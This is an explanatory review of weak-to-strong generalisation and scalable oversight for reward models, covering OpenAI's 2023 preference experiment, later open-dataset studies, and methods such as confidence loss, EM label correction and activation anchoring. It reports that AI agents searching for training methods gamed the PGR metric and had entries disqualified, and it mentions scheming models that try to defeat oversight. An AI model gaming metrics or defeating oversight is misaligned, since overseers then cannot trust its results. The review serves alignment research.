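Leike is the clearest advocate of the reduction, but he shares at least three of the doubts about it. His 2024 talk framed oversight as binary classification, but it also reported disappointing results on reward modelling and then turned to methods for helping judges. He described relying completely on generalisation as the "RLHF YOLO story", in which developers collect some preferences and hope that the model has truly understood human values. He had been sceptical of it himself, but thought researchers should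 run the experiment. He had earlier warned that a superhuman model might turn against its developers, but he also made what he called a bold claim, that getting models to use their full abilities on a task would solve much of the problem of deception too. One of his reasons was that a fully capable monitor could catch a model of similar size if misconduct is easier to detect than to commit.

### A technique or a hope

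Some of the disagreement is about what weak-to-strong generalisation is. Burns and colleagues define it as a phenomenon, as does the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), but the appendix by Burns and colleagues also lists "weak-to-strong generalization techniques" alongside RLHF and adversarial training. For a developer to carry it out as a technique, it would have to specify who labels which examples and how the student learns from them. In the plainest experiments, the procedure is ordinary training on imperfect labels, in the hope that the student will do better than those labels. Hase's lecture slides, *Scalable Reward Learning*, summarise scalable oversight as "improve our evaluation ability" and weak-to-strong generalisation as "just generalize correctly".

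The 2025 LessWrong post acknowledges that the approach could reasonably be called a hack, because training rewards the student for mimicking the weak labels and the benefit comes from its failure to do so. The post proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels, so that more data would not keep pushing the student towards imitation. This would at least give the method an explicit goal, although the post presents it as no more likely to produce superhuman performance. Burns and colleagues had already tried other additions, such as a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers when it disagrees with the supervisor. These additions can fairly be called techniques, even though none of them worked in every setting.

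The boundary between weak-to-strong generalisation and scalable oversight is also unclear. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) treats scalable oversight as one approach to weak-to-strong generalisation. If scalable oversight instead means any way of supervising a system that people can only partly evaluate, weak-to-strong training is a form of it. The labels matter little, but a safety argument depends on whether developers have more than a hope that the student generalised correctly. They can confirm that they followed a procedure, but correct generalisation is difficult to verify when people don't know the ground truth, as *AI Alignment* points out.

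### Findings that would settle the disputes

| Disputed question | Step at stake | Finding that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can students improve on weak preference labels as much as on weak benchmark labels? | 3 | With the same models and training method, students recover a similar share of the gap on both, including on preference data from new sources. A lasting shortfall would support the objection. |
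| Can developers safely optimise a policy against a weakly supervised reward model? | 4 | As optimisation increases, reliable judges who played no part in the training keep preferring the new outputs. Overoptimisation would show up as a rising score and falling approval. |
| Does the student learn what is better or what the judge would say? | 3 | The student chooses correctly on pairs where the judge makes predictable mistakes, even when it is capable of predicting those mistakes. |
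| Can assistance make the labels good enough? | 1 | Assisted judges become substantially more accurate on tasks with hidden correct answers, and the benefit lasts as the judged models improve. |
| Would either approach work on a scheming model? | 1 and 3 | The method still works when a red team supplies models that try to defeat it. Failure would be less conclusive, since the test may be too harsh. |
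| Can training on hard subjects that people can check replace training on unreliable labels? | 3 | A model trained with reliable labels on some hard subjects performs well on a different one, whose correct answers the experimenters withheld. |
| Is weak-to-strong generalisation a technique? | 3 | A fully specified procedure reliably beats ordinary training on weak labels across many tasks, and developers can choose its settings without ground truth. |

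## OpenAI's 2023 test on ChatGPT preference data

The usual evidence on whether step 3 holds for preferences is the reward-modelling experiment that Burns and colleagues published in December 2023. Reward modelling gave the weakest results of their three tasks. One change to the training helped, but the best result also relied on information that developers wouldn't have in practice.

### How the team trained the reward models

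The comparisons came from a mixture of the datasets used to train ChatGPT's reward models. OpenAI released code for the project, but the comparisons are proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the test on the same data.

As is usual for reward models, each one processed a dialogue twice, once with each reply, and scored the replies separately. The new last layer, or scalar head, started with the old layer's weights for one arbitrary word or word fragment.

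The weak supervisor's labels were probabilities, so they told the student which pairs the supervisor found close, as well as which reply it favoured.

Each student trained for one epoch (a single pass through its half of the data) in batches of 220 comparisons. The team let every run finish.

### Small gains from plain training

Students usually recovered about 10% of the performance gap between the supervisor and the strong ceiling. This share, called performance gap recovered (PGR), almost never exceeded 20%, even when the student was not much larger than the supervisor. On the language benchmarks, PGR was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students.

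The differences in accuracy behind these percentages are small. Burns and colleagues plot all the reward models between roughly 60% and 72% accuracy. For example, if a supervisor judges 62% of pairs correctly and the ceiling is 70%, a student with a PGR of 10% judges 62.8% correctly, or eight more pairs per thousand than its supervisor.

Larger students did hardly any better. In his 2024 talk, Leike showed a plot of accuracy against student size, with one curve for each supervisor. The curve for models trained on human labels climbs, while the curves for weakly supervised students are mostly flat. A constant PGR of 10% would produce this pattern. If a larger model raises the ceiling by 2 points, the student gains only 0.2 points, so the ability that weak labels fail to bring out grows with model size. On the language benchmarks, by contrast, PGR rose with student size.

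Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a somewhat larger one, which then labels data for a larger one still. Their chess experiments used two intermediate models before the final student. This helped considerably with chess, where plain training had recovered much less of the performance gap when the student was far larger than its supervisor. In preliminary experiments on the preference data, it brought no improvement.

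The team explains this result by saying that small steps help only where PGR falls as the gap widens, and that on preferences PGR stayed roughly constant. That can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the ceilings of successive models are evenly spaced and each of three rounds recovers 10% of the gap between the current supervisor and the next ceiling. The final student would then have a PGR of about 19%, compared with 10% for a single large step. Either the later rounds recovered less than the first, perhaps because errors carried over from model to model, or the improvement was too small to detect. In the example above, the improvement would be 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

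### Overfitting within one epoch

A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero, so more training on weak labels can make the student worse. These students overfitted even though they saw each comparison only once, because they learned patterns in the supervisor's errors that also applied to new pairs. Overfitting usually means memorising individual training examples, which tends to take several passes through the data.

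The student's accuracy on human labels typically rose throughout training when it was close in size to its supervisor, but when the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of the epoch. In a talk that OpenAI posted in February 2024, Burns and colleagues said that more data can therefore sometimes lower PGR. So the hospital could make its reward model worse by paying its judge to compare more programs.

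To measure how much overfitting lowered performance, the team tested students against human labels during training and recorded each one's best result. Stopping at that point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points. Developers couldn't do this in the situation the experiment simulates, because they wouldn't have those labels. The 5 points may be a slight overestimate, because the best of many noisy test results is partly luck.

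On the language benchmarks, using ground truth to decide when to stop training added 15 points compared with full training, and 10 points compared with a legitimate method that uses only the student's agreement with weak labels on held-out examples. The legitimate method therefore added about 5 points over full training. The team used it in their benchmark experiments but not on the preference data. This slightly disadvantages the preference results in the comparison, though 5 points would explain little of the difference.

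### Generative finetuning

Burns and colleagues suggest that the results may have been poor because comparing two replies doesn't come naturally to a model that has only learned to continue text. They call a concept salient when the model already represents it clearly. Earlier research had found that a language model trained further on online reviews comes to represent whether a review is positive or negative, even when the reviews are unlabeled. The team tried something similar with chat replies.

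Generative finetuning is an extra stage before the student trains on any preference labels. The student learns to predict the text of all the dialogues and replies in the comparison data, as it did with text in pretraining. The data include the replies that labellers ranked worst and don't indicate which ones they preferred. The team then attach the scalar head and train on the weak supervisor's labels as before. Developers ordinarily build reward models similarly, starting from a language model that has already learned to imitate good responses.

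Generative finetuning also improves reward models trained on human labels, so the team applied it to the strong ceiling as well. Otherwise, the student could have closed some of the gap just by having a better starting point. Against the higher ceiling, generative finetuning still raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The supervisor did not have the extra finetuning in these runs, but PGR also improved in a separate experiment where both supervisor and student had it.

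When the team combined generative finetuning with ground-truth early stopping, PGR reached about 30–40%. Burns and colleagues describe this as competitive with their results on language benchmarks and chess. The comparison is fair if it is with plain training on those tasks, although plain training did not use ground truth.

Part of the gain may come from the replies themselves. The team point out that people or stronger models can write some of them. These replies show the student what competent answers look like, which a GPT-2-level supervisor could not have taught it, though they don't show which reply a labeller preferred. The team call this leakage and compare it to benchmark tasks appearing in pretraining text. They suggest collecting replies only from weaker models, but leave that experiment to future work.

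The caveat matters most when no person or existing model can write a migration program as good as the policy's, which is also when the reduction would be most useful. The hospital would then have no expert examples on which to finetune the student. It could use the policy's own programs instead, since this stage needs no judge, but the ChatGPT experiment doesn't show how much of the 10-to-20-point gain would remain.

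### The confidence loss

The largest improvement in the paper came from the confidence loss, the added term that rewards a student for trusting its own answer over its supervisor's, and it appeared only on the language benchmarks. For a yes-or-no question x, let f(x) be the student's probability of "yes" and w(x) the supervisor's. The loss is

loss = (1 − α) CE(f(x), w(x)) + α CE(f(x), f̂(x)),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and f̂(x) is the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. The rounding gives 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t. The weight α determines how much the student's answer counts. Because cross-entropy is linear in its target, the formula is equivalent to training the student on the single blended label (1 − α)w(x) + αf̂(x).

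Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training would pull the student towards 0.3. With α = 0.75 and a threshold below 0.8, the blended label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in "yes". The team started α at zero and increased it over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The weak labels therefore had the most influence at the beginning, while the student was learning the task.

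The confidence loss increased median PGR on the 22 benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it slightly reduced performance for smaller students. In their announcement, Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

The choice of threshold limits the tasks on which developers can use the method. In each batch, the team set t so that exactly half of the student's answers counted as "yes". This prevents the student from satisfying the confidence term by giving the same answer to everything. It also assumes that half the correct answers are "yes", which was true of the benchmarks because the team had balanced the classes. With unequal classes, developers would have to estimate the proportions from the weak labels. This is practical with a few classes, but there are far too many possible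 essays or programs to specify how often each should occur. The balancing had little effect in most settings, though it made a significant difference in a few.

The confidence loss may have failed on preferences because it strengthens whatever the student already believes. This helps if pretraining has given the student mostly correct beliefs, as it probably has for science questions, but it would not help a student that has no clear idea of which chat reply a labeller would prefer. Class balancing doesn't explain the failure, because a comparison has only two possible labels and showing the replies in random order makes them equally common. The team's conjecture about salience fits the explanation based on the student's beliefs. In their talk, though, Burns and colleagues said they had some ideas about why reward models did worse but didn't really understand it.

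### Whether the result counts against RLHF

Burns and colleagues took their results as evidence that plain RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without additional work. The preference result supports this most directly, because RLHF already trains a reward model on human comparisons. In their 2024 conference version, they changed "will likely" to "may".

Leike argues that if labellers carry on as they do today, they will become weak supervisors once models are smarter than they are. If reward models trained on their labels then recover as little of the gap as OpenAI's did, the resulting models will be "severely under elicited", meaning that training fails to bring out much of what they can do. He calls the result "some amount of evidence" that RLHF won't scale and stresses that people are different from small models, so the argument is an analogy rather than a proof.

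The results can be read more optimistically, because the team tried only a few simple methods and had already improved on plain training. Burns and colleagues read them this way too, calling them highly encouraging overall. For preferences, the evidence for this reading is the following figures.

| Training method on preference data | Approximate PGR | Usable without ground truth? |
|---|---|---|
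| Plain training on weak labels | 10% | Yes |
| Bootstrapping | No improvement | Yes |
| Confidence loss | No improvement | Yes |
| Plain training, stopped with ground truth | 15% | No |
| Generative finetuning | 20–30% | Yes, but the replies may leak information |
| Generative finetuning, stopped with ground truth | 30–40% | No |

The figures of 15% and 20–30% come from adding the reported gains to the usual 10%. Only one method that a developer could use in practice made a difference, and it has the leakage problem. Improvement is clearly possible, so the pessimistic conclusion applies to plain training and doesn't show that weak preference labels can never be enough. But the paper's often-quoted figure of nearly 80% comes from benchmark questions, so it gives little reason for optimism about reward models.

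Choosing a method is also harder without correct labels. The team checked their student models against such labels many times while developing these techniques, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the benchmarks until the end. A developer without correct labels would need another way to discover that generative finetuning helps on preference data and that the confidence loss doesn't.

*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) disputes the gap that Burns and colleagues found between weak and human supervision, arguing that human preferences are too noisy for accuracy in predicting them to be a reliable test. In nearly half of the cases where a weak model and the human labeller chose different responses, the weak model's choice had the higher "gold reward", the study's standard of quality.

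However, purely random noise in the test labels would not lower PGR. Suppose the true accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling are 70%, 72% and 90%. The student then recovers 2 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of 10%. If a random fifth of the test labels are wrong, the measured accuracies become 62%, 63.2% and 74%, and PGR is 1.2/12, which is still 10%. The noise does make the differences in accuracy harder to measure, because it shrinks them.

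Consistent biases among the labellers could distort the result more. If they tend to prefer longer replies regardless of quality, the ceiling can learn this preference from their labels and score higher on the test as a result. A student that ignored length might judge quality just as well and still have a low PGR. Burns and colleagues report no separate measure of quality that could show how much of the gap comes from such biases, so 10% may understate what the students learned about good replies.

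### What the test left out

The experiment provides no direct evidence about step 4, because the team never trained a policy against any of these reward models. A reward model with a PGR of 10% is hardly better than its supervisor at judging responses, so even if the team had trained a policy that faithfully followed one, it would mostly have learned what the supervisor could already recognise as good.

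The data also contain no outputs beyond the labellers' understanding. The experiment uses human verdicts as ground truth, so it only makes sense for replies that people can compare reasonably well. A student with a PGR of 100% would match a model trained on ordinary human labels. The hospital needs a reward model that judges programs better than any of its staff can, and it could not use human verdicts to check whether a student had achieved that.

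The weak supervisor was a small language model standing in for a person. A small model makes mistakes because it lacks capability, while a person comparing long programs might make them because they are tired or impressed by confident documentation. To check the analogy, Burns and colleagues propose having third-grade children supervise the strongest models, and in the conference version they suggest using people who label examples outside their expertise. Either experiment would show whether a student model trained on people's mistakes recovers more or less of the performance gap than one trained on a small model's mistakes.

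The reward models also had to score each reply without first writing out any reasoning. In their talk, Burns and colleagues called this a simplification they intended to relax. A student that could check a reply step by step might rely less on its supervisor's labels, but it might also get better at predicting them.

The team did not report how their students performed on preference data from a new source. Le and colleagues studied that question in 2026.

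## Later tests on open preference datasets

Since 2023, other researchers have run similar experiments on public preference datasets with open models. In one study, AI agents found training methods that recovered almost all of the performance gap. Results in other studies vary widely with the models and datasets used.

### A search for better training methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to learn from weak labels. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The training pairs came from the public preference datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test combined unseen pairs from these datasets with pairs from the reward model benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

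Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. They trained the student on all the weak labels, trained it only on the confident ones, drew out its own judgements without labels, and taught it to write critiques that would help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23, not far above OpenAI's usual 0.1, so the poor 2023 result was not specific to ChatGPT's data.

Nine copies of Claude then worked in parallel, each from a different starting direction. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days and 800 total hours of work, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000.

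The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a PGR score. The winning method therefore didn't train on ground truth, but the agents needed scores based on ground truth to find it. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set. The agents also gamed the metric in several ways, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

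### Correcting weak labels with the student's own opinion

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them. Its four-step procedure uses expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard statistical technique for estimating hidden quantities, here the true preferences.

1. *Get the student's initial opinion.* Before any training, the strong model reads a prompt with both replies and chooses A or B. The procedure records the margin, log p(A) − log p(B). Three wordings of the prompt, each with the replies in both orders, would give six margins. Their average is the model's opinion, and their spread indicates how stable that opinion is.
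2. *Estimate the supervisor's reliability.* A small statistical model estimates how often the supervisor votes for A when A is better, and how often it does so when B is better. These rates vary from pair to pair. They depend on the supervisor's confidence, the size and stability of the student's margins, and whether the two models agree. The fit uses no true labels. It looks for the rates that make the supervisor's recorded votes most probable.
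3. *Combine the two opinions.* By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is proportional to the student's initial probability for A multiplied by the chance that the supervisor would have voted as it did if A were better.
4. *Train and repeat.* The student trains on the corrected probabilities. Its new predictions then help to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability and correct the labels again. The method runs this cycle twice.

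At the hospital, suppose the judge votes for program B and is right 65% of the time whichever program is better. The student initially gives program A a 70% chance of being better. The two products are 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.245 for A and 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195 for B, so the corrected label gives A a probability of 0.245/0.440, or about 56%. If the judge were right 90% of the time, the corrected label would give A only 21%. If the student initially gave A a 50% chance, the corrected label would be the same as the judge's, with A at 35%.

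OpenAI's confidence loss also combines the student's predictions with the supervisor's labels, but at any point in training it gives the student's predictions the same weight on every pair. The EM method can give the supervisor's labels more weight on some pairs than on others. It still has trouble with biases that the student and the judge share. If both favour tidy documentation, their agreement looks like evidence of quality, and without ground truth the method cannot reliably distinguish shared bias from quality.

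### How well the methods transferred

Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on other tasks, where the student had to verify mathematical answers or computer code. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. According to Anthropic, the better method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned method had about half that. The other method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

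These are useful tests of whether a method works on a new task, but their tasks have objectively correct answers. The researchers also tried the EM method on new preference data, using Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by 0.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but according to the research post it used the EM method, so we can't infer from this trial how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have done.

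The EM method failed because Sonnet 4's base model gave each reply close to a 50% chance of being the better one. In the hospital example, an initial probability of 52% for program A would move the label only from 35% to 37%. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They had made it choose A or B immediately, and its probabilities might have been further from 50% if it had reasoned first.

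The 0.97 result is evidence that weak preference labels, combined with what a small model learned in pretraining, can be enough to match training on true labels. But a developer without ground truth would have to choose the method in advance, and on the one new preference dataset the researchers tried, the method they chose made no measurable difference.

### Turning pairwise predictions into a reward

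Another of the agents' methods had a PGR of 0.93, but it doesn't produce a reward model of the usual kind. It trains 16 copies of the student, each of which reads both replies together and predicts the better one. The method first uses a probe to find, without labels, a direction in the student's internal representations that distinguishes better replies from worse ones. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which the probe and the weak supervisor agree. Finally, the method makes random changes to the student's parameters and moves towards those that make its predictions more confident, and more consistent when the order of the replies is swapped. This last stage also uses no labels, and a student that always chose the longer reply would do very well at it.

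At test time, each copy judges the pair in both orders. If f(A, B) is the predicted probability that A is better when A comes first, the copy's final prediction is

p(A better than B) = [f(A, B) + 1 − f(B, A)] / 2.

The method then combines the 16 predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones. The order of the replies therefore no longer matters, just as with a reward model.

The predictions can still be circular. Suppose the ensemble gives program A a 60% chance of beating B, B a 60% chance of beating C, and C a 60% chance of beating A. No set of scores could reproduce these predictions, because under the Bradley–Terry model the first two imply that A beats C about 69% of the time. A policy that kept switching to a program predicted to beat its current one would go from C to B to A and back to C, apparently improving each time. Le and colleagues note that predictors that take a pair of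 outputs as input are less suitable where each output needs its own score.

A developer could get around this by comparing every new output with a fixed set of reference outputs and using its average chance of winning as the score. With 16 models and two orders, each comparison would take 32 evaluations. Alternatively, the developer could have the ensemble label many pairs, then either train an ordinary reward model on those labels or train the policy on them directly with DPO. But the PGR of 0.93 measures how well the ensemble classifies pairs, and a reward derived from the ensemble might be less accurate.

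### Two model families, opposite results

Le and colleagues trained ordinary reward models in a May 2026 study. They used two model pairs, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct supervising Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B supervising Qwen3-8B. Three of the datasets concern helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL).

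The table shows the results of plain training on weak labels, with test pairs drawn from the same dataset as the training pairs. All figures are percentage points of accuracy, averaged over three runs. The gap is the ceiling's accuracy minus the supervisor's, and the gain is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's.

| Dataset | Llama gap | Llama gain | Qwen gap | Qwen gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
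| HelpSteer3 | 5.31 | 1.71 | 3.49 | −3.06 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.17 | 3.13 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| UltraFeedback | 2.37 | 1.74 | 0.46 | −0.41 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2.52 | 3.09 | 0.92 | 1.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.36 | 4.91 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| RAIL | 1.85 | 1.03 | 2.67 | −0.51 |

The Llama students did far better than OpenAI's. Their gains add up to 84% of the total gap, and they exceeded the ceiling on two datasets. The Qwen students' gains were negative on three of the six datasets and slightly negative in total. Unlike OpenAI's students, both 8-billion-parameter models had already been trained as assistants, so they may have already learned something about labellers' preferences, but that can't explain why only the Llama students did well.

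### Why PGR misleads when the gap is small

When the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is very small, a modest gain produces a very large PGR. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 71.5%, the ceiling's is 71.6% and the student's is 72.7%. The student has gained 1.2 points over the supervisor and the gap is 0.1 points, so its PGR is 1,200%. With a gap of 12 points, the same gain would give a PGR of 10%.

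Le and colleagues report a PGR of 1,537.5% for Qwen models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss. The supervisor's accuracy was 87.97%, the ceiling's 88.05% and the student's 89.20%. On the test set of 1,222 pairs, the ceiling therefore judged one more pair correctly than the supervisor did, and the student about fifteen more. With the same student, the PGR would have halved if the ceiling had judged one more pair correctly, and would have been about −1,500% if it had judged two fewer correctly. Accuracy varied between runs by around half a point, several times the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

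A PGR above 100% also raises doubts about the ceiling, because it means a student trained on worse labels outperformed the ceiling model. Presumably the ceiling model could have been trained better. If so, a better training recipe could raise a student's PGR without improving its use of weak labels, because the same recipe might have raised the ceiling just as much. OpenAI guarded against this by applying generative finetuning to both the student and the ceiling model, but Le and colleagues compare every method with the same ceiling.

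Developers can largely avoid the problem by choosing models with a large gap, as Wen and colleagues did, or by reporting the three accuracies alongside the ratio. Summing the gains and the gaps across several datasets before dividing, as with the Llama figure of 84%, also prevents one tiny gap from dominating the result.

### Performance on a different preference dataset

A deployed reward model will encounter prompts and replies unlike those in its training data, and users whose preferences differ from the original labellers'. This change is called preference shift. To simulate it, Le and colleagues trained the supervisor and student on one dataset, then tested them without further training on the other two datasets covering the same quality.

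Datasets meant to measure helpfulness can be very different. The average preferred reply in HelpSteer3 is 389 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The Anthropic data record simple choices by people, HelpSteer3 combines graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4 evaluations. Since reply length, the type of preference and its source all change together across the datasets, the experiment can't show which of them causes a failure.

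The study uses three measures of transfer.

- *Weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG)* is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's on the dataset they trained on.
- *Absolute out-of-distribution gain (AOG)* is the same difference on a dataset that neither has seen.
- *Net transfer score (NTS)* is the AOG minus any amount by which the student fell below its supervisor on the original dataset: NTS = AOG − max(0, −WRG).

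The third measure penalises a student that does better on other datasets by forgetting its original task. SEAM, an earlier method in which the strong model writes rationales that the weak model uses to choose labels, produced such a student. After training on HelpSteer3 with SEAM, Llama was 9.95 points more accurate than its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful but 15.67 points less accurate on HelpSteer3 itself, so its NTS was −5.72. The 9.95-point lead was also over a weak baseline, since the supervisor was right only 53% of the time on Anthropic Helpful, barely better than guessing.

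Some gains disappear completely. A Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless outperformed its supervisor by 3.09 points on that dataset, but on RAIL both were right 88.49% of the time. With the confidence loss, the student led by 3.26 points on Anthropic Harmless but trailed by 0.31 points on RAIL.

These cases are not typical, however. Under plain training, the student beat its supervisor in 22 of the 24 combinations of model family, training dataset and new test dataset. Its average lead was about 2.4 points on new datasets and 1.2 on the original ones. The new data is unfamiliar to the supervisor too, and it often loses more accuracy than the student does. Weak-to-strong gains thus hold up fairly well under preference shift, even though the reward models may not be accurate enough to use.

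The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, for example, was right on 75.74% of HelpSteer3 pairs but only 54.42% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, which is still 1.46 points more than its supervisor. A Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful's true labels reached 72.64%, 18.22 points more than the student. To find out how much of this gap was due to weak labels, Le and colleagues compared the student with a third model, trained on HelpSteer3's true labels, which reached 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful. So 11.66 points of the gap come from training on a different dataset, and 6.56 from training on weak labels.

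Averaged over all combinations, plain training left the student 6.37 points short of a model trained on the new dataset's true labels. Weak supervision accounted for 1.15 points of that gap. The other 5.22 remained even with true labels from the original dataset, so better labels alone would not have removed them.

Research on ordinary reward models also suggests that the problem is general. The best of the 24 reward models tested for *RMGAP* was only 49.27% accurate at picking the right response from several when the preferred style varied. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on simple reward models trained on each of four public datasets and all tested on UltraFeedback. The models generalised well only when preferred and rejected replies differed widely in score and the training comparisons covered the kinds of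 comparison in the test. Similarly, if two chess leagues never play each other, their results can be used to rank the players within each league but not to determine which league is stronger.

### Anchoring the student to its pretrained representations

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels from a single dataset pulls the student's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original strong model beside the student during training. Both process the same replies, and the student pays a penalty for internal activations that differ from the copy's:

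loss = weak-label loss + λ × (mean squared difference in activations).

The main version compares only the last layer's activations on the reply tokens. The researchers discard the frozen copy after training, so scoring a reply takes no more compute than before. The penalty resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, but it applies to a reward model's internal activations instead of a policy's output probabilities.

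When Llama trained on HelpSteer3, anchoring increased the student's lead over its supervisor from 1.71 to 3.57 points on HelpSteer3, from 1.46 to 8.19 on Anthropic Helpful, and from 4.80 to 7.93 on UltraFeedback. Stopping training early or changing fewer parameters helped too, but less consistently. Penalizing changes to the parameters, rather than the activations, produced a larger lead than anchoring on UltraFeedback (9.03 points) but a smaller one on Anthropic Helpful (4.16).

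The average improvement across all the experiments is smaller, with anchoring raising accuracy by about 1.1 points on the original dataset and 0.9 on new ones. On new datasets, anchoring reduced the accuracy loss caused by weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, so the anchored students were nearly as accurate as ordinary models trained on true labels from the original dataset.

Anchoring doesn't address the other 5.22 points, and sometimes it makes transfer worse. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 almost matched its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful after plain training, but scored 2.61 points below the supervisor with anchoring. Changing the strength of the penalty or the anchored layer did not solve this. If two groups of annotators have different preferences, preserving what the model learned in pretraining doesn't indicate which group's preferences now apply.

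In a small test of practical usefulness, the researchers used the Llama reward models to pick the best of four replies to UltraFeedback prompts. The model trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best one 48.9% of the time with anchoring and 45.2% without. The researchers left training a policy against these models to future work.

### Supervisors that label unfamiliar data

In the experiments by Le and colleagues, the supervisor labels the same kind of data it learned from. This might not be true of the hospital's judge, since the staff may have learned to evaluate short scripts and now have to compare enormous programs. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* by training small reward models on comparisons about helpfulness, then having them label pairs about harmlessness.

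Only the supervisors in this study are reward models. The strong model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on their labels with DPO, and GPT-4o judged how often its replies improved on those it gave before training. With one supervisor, PGR was 21.8% when the supervisor had learned from data on a different subject and 23.3% when it had learned from harmlessness data. In the team's image experiments, by contrast, strong models often ended up worse than their supervisors when the images changed. The preference comparison is loose because the strong model had three times as many training pairs in the unfamiliar setting, and the paper lists the same baseline win rate for both sets of supervisors.

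The team's method, RAVEN, uses three supervisors and learns a weight for each one. The student starts with pairs that all three label the same way. Training then adjusts these weights along with the student, so that supervisors whose labels fit the student's predictions count for more. PGR rose to 58.9% with unfamiliar data and 52.8% with familiar data, while averaging the supervisors gave 40.6% and 22.5%.

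RAVEN needs no ground truth to choose its weights, and in the image experiments it usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor. The team's explanation assumes that the supervisors' combined prediction is usually close to the best supervisor's prediction. If most of the hospital's judges favored tidy documentation, the student would learn that preference from the pairs on which they agreed, and the one judge who noticed the missing allergy lists might lose influence.

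Work on process reward models, which score each step of reasoning instead of only the finished output, also relies on agreement. Scoring each step could help with a long program, where a single label doesn't show what went wrong. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to check reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. They had no expert labels for the steps, so they took a majority vote among several automatic labellers. They then sorted the steps by whether the labellers agreed on each one and whether they agreed on steps similar to it.

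The reward model had to choose the best of eight chains of reasoning about a type of cell absent from its training data. When it was trained on all 351,000 examples, its chosen answers scored 64.0% on F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. Taking the most common of the candidate answers scored 55.6%. Training on a selection of 100,000 examples, balanced across the levels of agreement, did slightly better, at about 64.5%. Selecting noisy labels carefully can therefore at least greatly reduce the amount of training.

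The study is weak-to-strong only in a broad sense. One of the labellers had 32 billion parameters, while the student had 4 billion. More importantly, the labellers knew the correct final answer when they judged the steps. The hospital has no such answer to give its judges, and without expert labels for the steps there is no strong ceiling from which to calculate a PGR.

### Why preferences may be harder than benchmark questions

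Annotator disagreement is the most obvious difference between preferences and school science questions. But purely random disagreement in the test labels wouldn't lower PGR, and Le and colleagues didn't find lower PGR on noisier datasets. Their Llama student recovered 99% of the gap on Anthropic Helpful, where the Llama ceiling's accuracy was only 73%, and 56% on RAIL, where the ceiling's accuracy was 91%. Two datasets with small gaps aren't conclusive, but noise alone doesn't seem to explain OpenAI's result. Systematic disagreement between groups of annotators is a better explanation for poor transfer from one dataset to another.

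Small gaps explain why later studies disagree so much. The average gap in the table above is 2.2 points, so a difference of half a point between runs can change PGR by more than 20 percentage points. But small gaps should make PGR much too high in some cases and much too low in others. OpenAI consistently found a PGR of roughly 10% across many pairs of models, which looks more like a real limit on what plain training achieves.

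The remaining explanation is Burns and colleagues' conjecture that pretrained models represent the relevant concepts less clearly for preferences than for benchmark questions. Several later findings fit it. The EM method worked when the student's predictions about the replies were already useful before training, and failed on Sonnet 4, where they were weak. The agents' method that relied on the student's untrained predictions likewise failed on code, where those predictions were poor. That failure suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to preferences and could affect any task on which the student's initial predictions are poor.

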